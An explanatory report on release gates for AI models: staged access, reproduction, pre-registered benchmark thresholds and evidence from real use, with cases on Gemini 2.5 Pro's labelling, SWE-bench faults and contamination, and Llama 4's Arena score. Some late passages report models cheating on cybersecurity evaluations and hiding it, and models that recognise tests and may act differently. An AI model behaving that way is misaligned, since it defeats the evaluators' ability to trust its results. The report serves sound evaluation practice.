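# Release gates for AI artifacts: reproduction, benchmark thresholds and evidence of real use

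## What a release gate is and what evidence it can ask for

A release gate is a set of written conditions that an AI model, or some other AI product, must meet before its developer opens it to more people. The gate also specifies who decides whether the product has met the conditions and what happens if it has not. The word "gate" was used earlier in product development. In Stage-Gate, a process companies use to manage new products, a project passes a gate before each phase of work, where business leaders from several departments choose one of four outcomes: go, kill, hold or recycle.

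AI developers have a particular reason to use release gates, because they publish claims about their models that outsiders often cannot check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. A developer that adopts a gate commits to producing certain evidence before launch. That evidence can be an outside team's reproduction of the developer's result, a benchmark score that meets a threshold set before the test, or a record of real use.

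### Artifacts, stages and releases

An artifact is anything a developer hands over for others to use or build on: a model, a dataset, a benchmark, a tool, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software). The Association for Computing Machinery's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses the word more narrowly, to mean a digital object that researchers created for a study or that their experiment generated, such as a script or a file of raw data. The wider sense suits gates better because a faulty benchmark can mislead as many people as a faulty model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark that tests scientific agents on natural hazards, has seven gates of its own, one of which requires a program to regenerate the correct answers identically on every run.

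A stage is a level of access. The first stage is internal use, followed by a limited preview for named or approved users, then general availability to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms. A release is a move from one stage to a wider one, so an artifact can have several releases and gates.

In everyday speech, "release" means only the last of these moves. California's statute on the largest AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses a different line. It counts a model as deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it, unless the third party has access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Giving an outside laboratory access to test a model before launch therefore doesn't count as deployment under the statute.

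The last stage is irreversible for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a gate before the download has to work the first time.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a coding model and claims that it solves at least 80% of the tasks in a 400-task benchmark. The model, the benchmark and every number about them are invented.

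### The four parts of a gate

A gate consists of a criterion, the evidence that counts towards it, a decider, and a consequence of failure.

The criterion is the condition that must be true. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires each criterion to make a specific claim that a measurement could disprove, such as "zero injected instructions cause a real action". The criterion must be code that returns pass or fail, with no reviewer interpreting a document. Passing it must not break any earlier gate, so all the tests run again at every change. Soni also writes the test before the feature, so that a system that proposes changes to itself does not choose its own target.

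Some worthwhile criteria can never be written as code, such as whether the documentation describes known faults honestly, and a developer may reasonably keep a few of them. The criterion for the invented coding model is easy to write down. The model must solve at least 320 of the 400 tasks under a named version of the harness, the software and settings that run a model on a benchmark and score its answers. Here 320 is the threshold, the value a measurement must reach or, for other criteria, stay under.

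A release gate needs a rule for missing evidence. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses on systems that answer questions from a client's own documents. Records arrive incomplete, and the models that score the answers sometimes return unusable output. A gate that averages the remaining scores confuses "measured as bad" with "not measured". Their gate therefore has four outcomes (promote, manual review, block, not evaluable), and absent evidence can never lead to promotion. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a project in which a small model trains on problems it proposes itself, uses a simpler rule that counts any unmeasured check as a failure. Under either rule, a team can't get a system through the gate by skipping a test it would do badly on.

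The decider can be a person, a committee or a program. Soni lets automated tests decide everything except changes that loosen the system's safety policy, which a human must approve. The system can tighten that policy on its own. In the consulting firm's gate, software promotes some cases and consultants review the rest. When a program decides, nobody can argue for a different result just before a launch. But whoever chose the program's thresholds is also a decider, even if the gate doesn't name them.

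A gate with no consequence for failure is only a report. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a graded scheme for applications built on language models. The gate passes a build that meets every threshold, holds one that narrowly misses for the engineers, and rejects one if any measure falls below a critical line, for example 70% of the target. In *EarthVerse*, a failed gate sends the task back to the stage responsible for the fault. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, an operator can return users to the release from which the current one was trained. The developer of the invented coding model can't do this once the weights are public, so the only meaningful consequence is not to publish them.

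Even a careful gate lets some bad releases through. In simulations by Zeloni and colleagues, the settings they call decision-grade promoted between 22.2% and 35.1% of new versions that were worse than the old ones, while a naive gate promoted 29.3% to 41.8%.

### Three kinds of evidence

Reproduction tests whether someone else can get the developer's result. How much it shows depends partly on who counts as someone else. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines third parties as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which read literally could include a colleague from another department. Brundage and colleagues also call for freedom from commercial and political influence and open disclosure of financial ties. Even a fully independent reproducer can pass a bad artifact, because errors in the developer's materials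 carry over into the reproduction. Before their main runs, Zeloni and colleagues caught a bug in their own pipeline that silently capped how many documents reached the scoring model, and anyone who had rerun the uncorrected code would have gotten the same wrong numbers.

A benchmark threshold tests whether the artifact reaches a level that the developer named before seeing the result. The developer can prove that order by pre-registration, which means recording the test, the threshold and the analysis in a dated place that is public or held by a trusted third party. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered four criteria on a public research registry at 00:36 UTC on 1 October 2026, and later amended the entry so that the same four applied to the model that Li finally released. A model can still meet a threshold set in advance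 and be poor at the job if its training data contained the test. The invented coding model might reach 320 tasks because its training data included the solutions, then do badly on a company's private code. Outsiders can rarely rule this out. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

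Evidence from real use shows whether the artifact works for people who have their own purposes for it. Deployment evidence is what the developer or others observe about its behaviour while real users rely on it. Adoption evidence is signs that independent parties chose the artifact and kept using it, similar to the Internet standards rule that requires independent working implementations. Popularity can be badly misleading. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users to excess. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in live comparisons seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and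 it rolled the update back, as its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* records. In *2nd May 2025*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and live comparisons overrule the experts. People tend to enjoy flattery, so the users' approval could not have exposed this fault.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

The table below defines three similar terms for checks that differ greatly in strength. The definitions come from ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, and the last column applies them to the invented coding model.

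| Term | Who does the work | Whose materials | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The original team | Its own | The developer reruns its harness and again gets 80% |
| Reproduce | An independent team | The original team's | Outsiders run the developer's weights, harness and 400 tasks |
| Replicate | An independent team | Its own, made completely independently | Outsiders write their own harness and tasks and test the model with those |

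ACM once used the last two terms the other way round. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it swapped them to match other sciences. Badges on papers up to 14 May 2020 follow the old meanings, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 certifies what ACM now calls reproduction. A gate that requires only "independently replicated" results is therefore ambiguous.

The older version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* describes rerunning an author's own materials as a weak check, though an important first step. Replication is stronger because it does not inherit the developer's bugs, but it takes more work and a failure is harder to interpret. If outsiders measure 65% on their own tasks, the developer can answer that those tasks were harder.

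ACM's full definitions also require the second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision", a condition that gate-writers tend to forget. If outsiders get the invented model to solve 316 tasks instead of 320, whether they have reproduced the claim depends on a tolerance that should have been written down beforehand.

### Claims of performance and claims of safety

A release gate can test a claim that an artifact performs as described or a claim that it is safe enough to release. In the position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of claim descriptive and the second normative. "The model scores X% on a benchmark" is descriptive, but it becomes normative when someone uses the score to argue that a mitigation is adequate, that a model is below a danger threshold, or that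 a release should go ahead.

Reproduction can settle most of a claim like "it solves 80% of the tasks", because the claim is about a number and outsiders have obtained the same number. For "it refuses 94% of harmful prompts, so it is safe to release", reproduction confirms the 94% but not that the model is safe to release. Somebody still has to argue that those were the right prompts and that failing to refuse 6% of them is tolerable.

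A high score on a coding test shows that a model has the ability, but a low score on a test of dangerous ability shows only that the testers did not bring it out. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models now distinguish tests from deployment and behave differently in each. If the invented coding model solved 95% of its tasks, that would strengthen the performance claim, but it should also worry whoever signs off on safety, because skill at writing code is also skill at writing attacks. Developers who worry about this set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards.

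Evidence from real use is also stronger for some questions than for others. A month of limited preview without reported problems is good evidence that the artifact serves ordinary customers well, but weak evidence about rare, deliberate misuse, because the developer chose the preview's users and attackers are unlikely to be among them.

Safety claims therefore also need a statement of what would have counted against them, which performance claims mostly include already. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, requires a developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

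In practice, reproducibility falls as the stakes of a claim rise, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. They rate it as high for standard image-recognition results, moderate for general capability benchmarks, low for safety evaluations and near zero for broad conclusions about systemic risk. These ratings are their own judgement in a paper that argues for reform, so the trend matters more than the exact ratings. They accept that publishing a test for weapons knowledge might spread that knowledge, and propose confidential review instead. If confidential review is also impossible, their proposal lets the developer describe its experience but not use it to justify a release.

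### Whether any large developer combines all three

No large developer appears to publish a single gate that requires reproduction, a pre-set benchmark threshold and evidence of real use together. The closest thing to a full survey is the index by Wan and colleagues, which covers the flagship models of 13 companies as of May 2025 and so predates the current generation. Twelve of the companies disclosed evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Seven disclosed their release stages and seven disclosed risk thresholds. None gave detailed statistics on how much people used the model. IBM came closest to the full combination, disclosing reproducible evaluations, release stages and risk thresholds. Such disclosures amount to a gate only if the company also commits to hold a model back when the evidence falls short.

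The parts of a release gate exist separately. Research publishers' badges cover reproduction, developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and staged release gathers evidence from real use. Model cards (published documents on a model's intended use, tests and limits) and system cards (the same for a whole product) report the scores. Faults that surface later are dealt with through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells whoever can fix it before telling the public.

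The scarcest evidence comes from outside assessors with non-public access. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, and that companies that do give access can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. California's law goes a little further towards a real gate. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their use of third-party assessors, and how they review both the assessments and their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. The developers still set the thresholds and make the deployment decision themselves.

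## Setting the stages and the moment of release

A developer has to write down its release stages before it can write the gates between them. For each stage, it should record who has access, what evidence that access can produce, and whether it can revoke that access.

### A ladder of five stages

Five stages cover most AI artifacts. The limited preview is the one the table calls "named partners".

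| Stage | Who has access | Evidence it can yield | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated systems | Benchmark scores, faults that staff run into, logs of agents at work | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Named partners | Testers and customers whom the developer picks one by one | Reproduction by outsiders, reports from a few real workplaces | Mostly: access ends when the developer ends it, but partners keep what the model produced |
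| Opt-in preview | Anyone who signs up and accepts the preview terms, sometimes up to a cap | How strangers use the artifact, complaints, early signs of misuse | Partly: the developer can close the preview, but not reverse what users did with it |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms | Rare faults that show up only at scale, whether customers stay | Partly, and at a cost to customers who have come to depend on it |
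| Downloadable weights | Anyone, including people who ignore the terms | Reproduction and modification by anyone, download counts, but no logs of use | No |

Few artifacts need all five stages. Many commercial models never go past general availability, and a small laboratory without spare servers may go straight from giving named partners access to offering a download. Skipping a stage means losing the evidence it would have provided, and the developer should record that in the gate.

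The biggest change comes at the opt-in preview, when the developer stops choosing its users. This is the first stage that provides evidence of how strangers use the product and at which they can do harm with it. Evidence about dangerous abilities therefore has to be complete before the preview opens, while evidence about whether customers like the product can wait until the preview has been running for a while.

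Hosted access is fairly easy to withdraw. By May 2025 Google had ended free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro through its API, as Ye (2025) told a mailing list at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But withdrawing a model only stops further use. The code it wrote is still running in other people's products, and anyone who learned something dangerous from it still knows it.

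### Why weights need the whole gate first

The developer of a hosted model can reasonably leave some evidence until after release, because if a month of general availability reveals a fault, it can fix the model or take it down. Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. So before publishing the weights, the developer has to check every criterion that could stop the release.

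This creates a problem because downloadable weights are also the best material for outside checks. Anyone can rerun the benchmark and look for faults that the developer missed. The developer can get around this by giving the weights to a few named testers earlier, under a contract that forbids sharing them. The weights could still leak, but the developer gets the results before it decides whether to release them publicly.

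A hosted preview is a poor substitute for giving testers early access to the weights, because its users interact with the model through any filters and monitoring the developer runs. People who download the weights get the model alone and can retrain it. If a developer sees no misuse in a three-month preview, either its filters worked or nobody tried very hard to misuse the model. Testers with early access to the weights should therefore try to retrain the model to do what it refuses to do.

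Nobody else is likely to take over the responsibility either. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the new provider only if the change is significant. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A small round of retraining to remove a model's refusals would normally use far less.

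Easier thresholds on dangerous abilities are reasonable for a model weaker than those already available for download, since withholding it protects nobody. That doesn't justify delaying the tests until after release, or relaxing the checks on performance claims, which can just as easily be false for a weak model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

If a developer hasn't defined "release", it can postpone a condition that applies "before release" by calling the launch something else, and it may do so in good faith. Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 led to a public dispute over this issue.

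Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with the label "experimental" and no model card. In the Gemini app, only paying subscribers could use it at first. Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet* reports that Google opened it to all Gemini users on 29 March, explaining that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available* adds that non-paying users had tighter usage limits.

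Journalists soon asked about the missing card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, recount that Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on its major public releases, and had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming". The next day, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that the model was an experimental release, put out in a limited way to collect feedback, and that the card would come with the production launch. Five days earlier, however, Google had opened the model to its free users, whom TIME numbers in the hundreds of millions, which is hard to reconcile with a limited release.

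Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. By then the model was called a "preview", although the card's benchmark scores came from the experimental version. A footnote in the card's 9 May edition confirms that the two names had referred to one model. By that time "preview" also meant a newer model, dated 6 May, which scored 75.6% instead of 70.4% on one coding benchmark, but 83.0% instead of 86.7% on a mathematics competition. When the Gemini app switched its label from "experimental" to "preview" that week, Google said that these were just name changes, according to Li's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into 'preview'* (2025) on the news site 9to5Google.

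However, the documentation depended on the release label. Google published no model card for the "experimental" release and a short one for the "preview". It promised the detailed technical report only after general availability, and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) dates a longer report to late June. On 28 April, 34 days after launch, Google added 17 pages on specific safety tests. In the 9 May edition, it reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the level it considers dangerous. People outside the company would have wanted a result like this at launch.

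On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press reports counted 60 British parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, some from the devolved legislatures. The signatories accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked it to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, set a timetable for safety reports, and name its outside testers for each model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But it told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after 25 March.

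The letter is imprecise in places. It describes a minimal card as appearing "a month later", but that card took 22 days, and a much fuller one followed within five weeks. The Seoul wording that the signatories rely on requires companies to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google says it did. The quoted passages set no date for publication, so Google could publish late and still claim to have kept its promise. The signatories have a stronger case about the label. Google's card records that an internal council reviewed the safety tests and "made release decisions", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the real release was still to come. Both sides would have had much less to argue about if the commitments had defined "deploying" and set a deadline for the reports.

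Google was more cautious with another part of the same family, an enhanced reasoning mode called Deep Think. In a later announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, the company said it had begun testing the mode and was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice.

### What counts as release in law

Legislators have also had to decide what counts as a release. None of the three main laws exempts an artifact because it has a label such as "experimental" or "preview". The laws differ in how they treat internal use and access for testers.

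The EU AI Act ties most duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which it defines as first making a model available on the Union market. Making a model available means supplying it commercially for others to use or pass on, even free of charge. The European Commission's guidelines give nine examples, including offering a model through a programming interface, uploading it to a public repository, building it into a web chatbot, and copying it onto a customer's own computers. So a free public preview counts. A preview for a handful of paying partners very probably counts too, since the definition sets no minimum number of users, though the Commission wants each case assessed separately. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will follow them when it uses its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026.

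Internal use can count as well. The ninth example is a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A company that screens job applicants with an unreleased model seems to be covered. It is less clear whether the example covers engineers who use an unreleased model to write code for a product on sale, because that depends on whether the use is "essential". General EU product guidance doesn't resolve this. According to the law firm Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), the Commission's handbook on product rules still exempts products that a manufacturer makes for its own use, but one of its newer examples suggests that supplying such products to employees is placing them on the market.

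Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they place it on the market. This applies to models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code also requires signatories to carry out the risk process before a significant update. A model is placed on the market only once, so opening it from subscribers to everyone would not by itself be a second placing. A developer that wants a check at that point has to put it in its own gate.

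None of this bound Google in March 2025, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified model to third parties other than its testers. The largest developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

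The exception for evaluation could cause trouble. Doshi described an experimental release as a way to collect feedback and improve the model, and a lawyer could try to present that as access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. I don't think that argument would work for a public chatbot, whose users come to get their own work done. It is more plausible for a preview with fifty companies that have agreed to send weekly reports but also use the model to earn money.

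California law doesn't count internal use of a model as deployment, but it still regulates it. The largest developers must explain in their published frameworks how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

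New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). It defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and has a similar rule on internal-use summaries. One duty applies well before deployment, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts but contains no safety evidence, so it works as a registration rather than a gate.

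### Judging a stage by who can use the artifact

The dispute and the statutes both support judging a stage by who can use the artifact, whatever the stage is called. The developer can do this by asking three questions.

- Can someone whom the developer has not individually approved get access? If so, the stage is public. A price doesn't change this, and neither does a waiting list that lets everybody in.
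- Can outsiders use the artifact for their own purposes? If so, it is more than an evaluation, even if the developer is also collecting feedback.
- Can they keep a copy? If so, the step is irreversible for as many people as have one.

By this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro became public on 25 March, when anyone could get it by subscribing. Opening it to free users four days later gave many more people access. The change of label from "experimental" to "preview" did not in itself make the model more public.

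The label "experimental" can still be useful. It tells customers that the model may change or disappear, and a developer that wants evidence from real use has to give people access at some point. The developer can keep the label as long as the gate's conditions depend on access rather than on what the model is called.

Under this test, a preview capped at 1,000 strangers and a launch to 100 million people are both public. The difference in size matters a lot for ordinary faults, because a small preview harms few people before the developer notices, so its gate can reasonably require less evidence. But if a model has an ability that would let one person do serious damage, even 1,000 strangers may be too many. That is a reason to limit such a model to named partners for longer, as developers did with some frontier models in 2026.

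### The ladder for the invented coding model

The developer of the invented coding model wants the last stage to be a public download. Its gate begins by defining release: "The model is released when anyone we have not individually approved can use it, or when anyone outside the company holds the weights without a duty to delete them." The numbers below are also invented.

1. **Internal use.** Sixty engineers use the model for four weeks, and the developer runs its own harness. If the model solves fewer than 320 tasks, it goes back to training.
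2. **Named partners.** Two outside teams get the weights under a contract that requires them to delete their copies afterwards. One reruns the benchmark and the other tries to retrain the model into writing attack code. Meanwhile fifteen companies use a hosted version. If either team finds a serious problem, the developer ends all access.
3. **Opt-in preview.** The first 5,000 people who sign up can use the hosted model for eight weeks. The developer doesn't vet them, so under its own definition this is the release, and the model card and the safety results have to be out on the first day. If a fault appears, the developer closes the preview.
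4. **General availability.** Anyone can use the hosted model for three months. The developer can still return users to an earlier version.
5. **Downloadable weights.** The named decider confirms in writing that the model has met every criterion, and that the file for download is identical to the one that the outside teams and preview users had. If the developer has retrained the model in the meantime, it repeats the stages whose evidence came from the old version.

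The legal release date may be earlier than the date the developer calls the release. If one of the fifteen companies is in the EU and the model is general enough for the AI Act to apply, the developer has probably placed it on the market in the second stage, weeks earlier. The gate should therefore list both dates and the documents due on each.

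## Choosing a benchmark that can support the decision

At the first stage of its ladder, the developer of the invented coding model sends the model back to training if it solves fewer than 320 of the 400 tasks. If many of the tasks have faulty answer keys, or the training data included the solutions, the developer will release the model or hold it back for the wrong reason. The developer therefore has to check the benchmark before setting a threshold.

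A widely used benchmark is not necessarily a good one. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for design, implementation, documentation and maintenance, drawn from earlier literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. A benchmark earned 15 points for each criterion it fully met, 10 for each it partly met, 5 if its makers only mentioned the issue, and otherwise none. At least two reviewers scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a result, and an average of 10 counted as reasonably good. Quality varied widely, and most of the benchmarks did not report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy to replicate.

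The reviewers worked from the makers' own papers, websites and code, so a high score shows careful construction and documentation, but not that the answers are right. More recent audits checked the tasks one at a time and found serious faults in two of the main coding benchmarks.

### Tasks that resemble the claimed use

The original SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its problems from resolved bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A good score on it is evidence that a model can make repairs and small additions to public Python code. The benchmark doesn't cover other programming languages or private code with poor documentation, which matters if the developer of the invented model claims that it "solves programming tasks" for businesses.

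One sign of a mismatch is that a model improves on the benchmark but hardly anywhere else. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) produced this effect deliberately using Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set closely correlated with the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited.

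A developer can check whether a benchmark reflects the claimed use by collecting a few dozen tasks from the model's expected users, then running several existing models on both those tasks and the benchmark. If the two rankings differ greatly, the benchmark measures something other than the claimed use, and the developer has to find a better benchmark or narrow the claim to what the benchmark covers.

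### Scoring that is right

SWE-bench scores a model's code by running hidden tests on it. The tests come from the human programmers' original change, and they can depend on details that aren't in the problem description. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a model fails if it fixes the problem but gives its function another name.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. Developers then widely reported scores on it at model launches, but the company abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. Most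 of the faulty tests required one particular implementation or checked for features that the description left out.

The auditors chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers counted 249. This time some faults helped the models, because the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The highest-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. Even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it passed at least 56 of the 200. These passes may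 come from weak tests, lucky guesses at hidden requirements or memory of the original solution.

Faulty scoring can therefore push a result up or down, and an audit that looks only at failures will miss wrong solutions that were scored as passes. If the invented model solves 320 tasks, its developer should have engineers read all 80 failures and a random sample of the passes. They should first check an earlier model's results in the same way, so that the new model's result doesn't influence which tasks they throw out.

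### Test items that leaked into training

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is a particular risk for benchmarks built from public code. One warning sign is a correct answer to a task that is nearly impossible to solve from its description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned both a parameter that the description did not require and the software version that introduced it.

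OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description and human-written fix for each task, and had it question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns about what they could recall. A judging program rated how much new detail the models gave, and a second check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

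This method proves that a model remembers particular tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points that memory adds to its score. Evaluators can estimate this better by writing new tasks of the same kind and difficulty after the model's training data is final, then comparing its scores on the old and new tasks. A large drop suggests contamination, though the new tasks may simply be harder. The developer can also search its own training data for the test items. Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and filter out any file containing it.

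Private tasks reduce the risk further. OpenAI cites GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, but acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

### Room below the ceiling

A benchmark stops distinguishing good models from better ones as scores approach its ceiling, which is often well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified has about 82 faulty tasks out of 500, so a model that had not seen the answers would score at most around 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, after rising only six points in six months. A gate set at 85% would have nearly required contamination.

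A benchmark can also saturate during a release. On SWE-Bench Pro, the top pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, not much longer than the invented model took to go from internal use to a public download. Before choosing a benchmark, the developer should run several existing models on it, including a weak one. If the weak model clears the proposed threshold, passing will be little evidence of the new model's ability. If the strong models score within a few points of each other, the developer should check whether their remaining failures are on broken tasks.

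BetterBench's criteria include reporting a benchmark's floor and ceiling along with human and random performance. A developer can use these figures to see how much of the scale is usable.

### A fixed harness

The same model can get different scores on the same tasks if the harness changes. OpenAI found that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail simply because of the operating system or Python version. The time limit, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model can also affect scores.

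A simple way to find such faults is to run the benchmark's own reference solutions through the harness. All 400 should pass, and any that fail point to a problem in the set-up or the task. The developer can then run one model several times on two different machines. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something in the harness is still uncontrolled. Once the harness is stable, the developer should freeze its version and record every setting, which also lets outsiders reproduce the published score.

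The harness should also block access to the internet and to the scoring files. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested trying to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, for example by looking up answers online. Someone should read a sample of the logs, because a forbidden shortcut can look like a success in the final score.

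### Llama 4 Maverick and the best of many versions

Sometimes the benchmark is acceptable, but the score comes from a different model than the one released. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on 5 April 2025 and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The score came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and updated their policies. When the released version joined the leaderboard, it placed around 32nd.

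Later that month, Singh and colleagues argued that the problem went beyond one model. They analysed about 2 million votes and found that a few companies could test many private versions on the Arena and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 between January and March.

Choosing the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Those scores were within each other's margins of error, so a company that can keep the higher one gains an advantage. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

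How much a company gains from many attempts is less clear. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, but the detailed description gives about 50 points for 20. A 100-point lead on the Arena's scale corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, so either figure could change a ranking. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

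The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and questionable analysis, and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not test them. That is a reasonable defence of keeping unreleased models off the leaderboard, but it doesn't address the statistical objection, which concerns the score of the released version. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

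The same thing can happen inside a company without a leaderboard. Suppose the hypothetical developer has ten versions of its model, each with a 78% chance of solving any given task. A single version would reach 320 tasks about 18% of the time. If the developer tests all ten and reports the best, it will report a passing score about 87% of the time, even though every version falls short of the claim.

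The developer can avoid this by choosing among its versions on a separate set of tasks, then running only the chosen version on the 400 tasks, once. The gate should require a log of every run on the 400 tasks, and a digital fingerprint of the model file that produced the score so that anyone can check that it matches the download.

### Models that suspect a test

All these checks assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, can change its behaviour. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often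 the model believed it was being tested, or how often the suspicion changed its behaviour.

Anthropic's own, narrower measure is the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal activity links test awareness to a concrete choice. It was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

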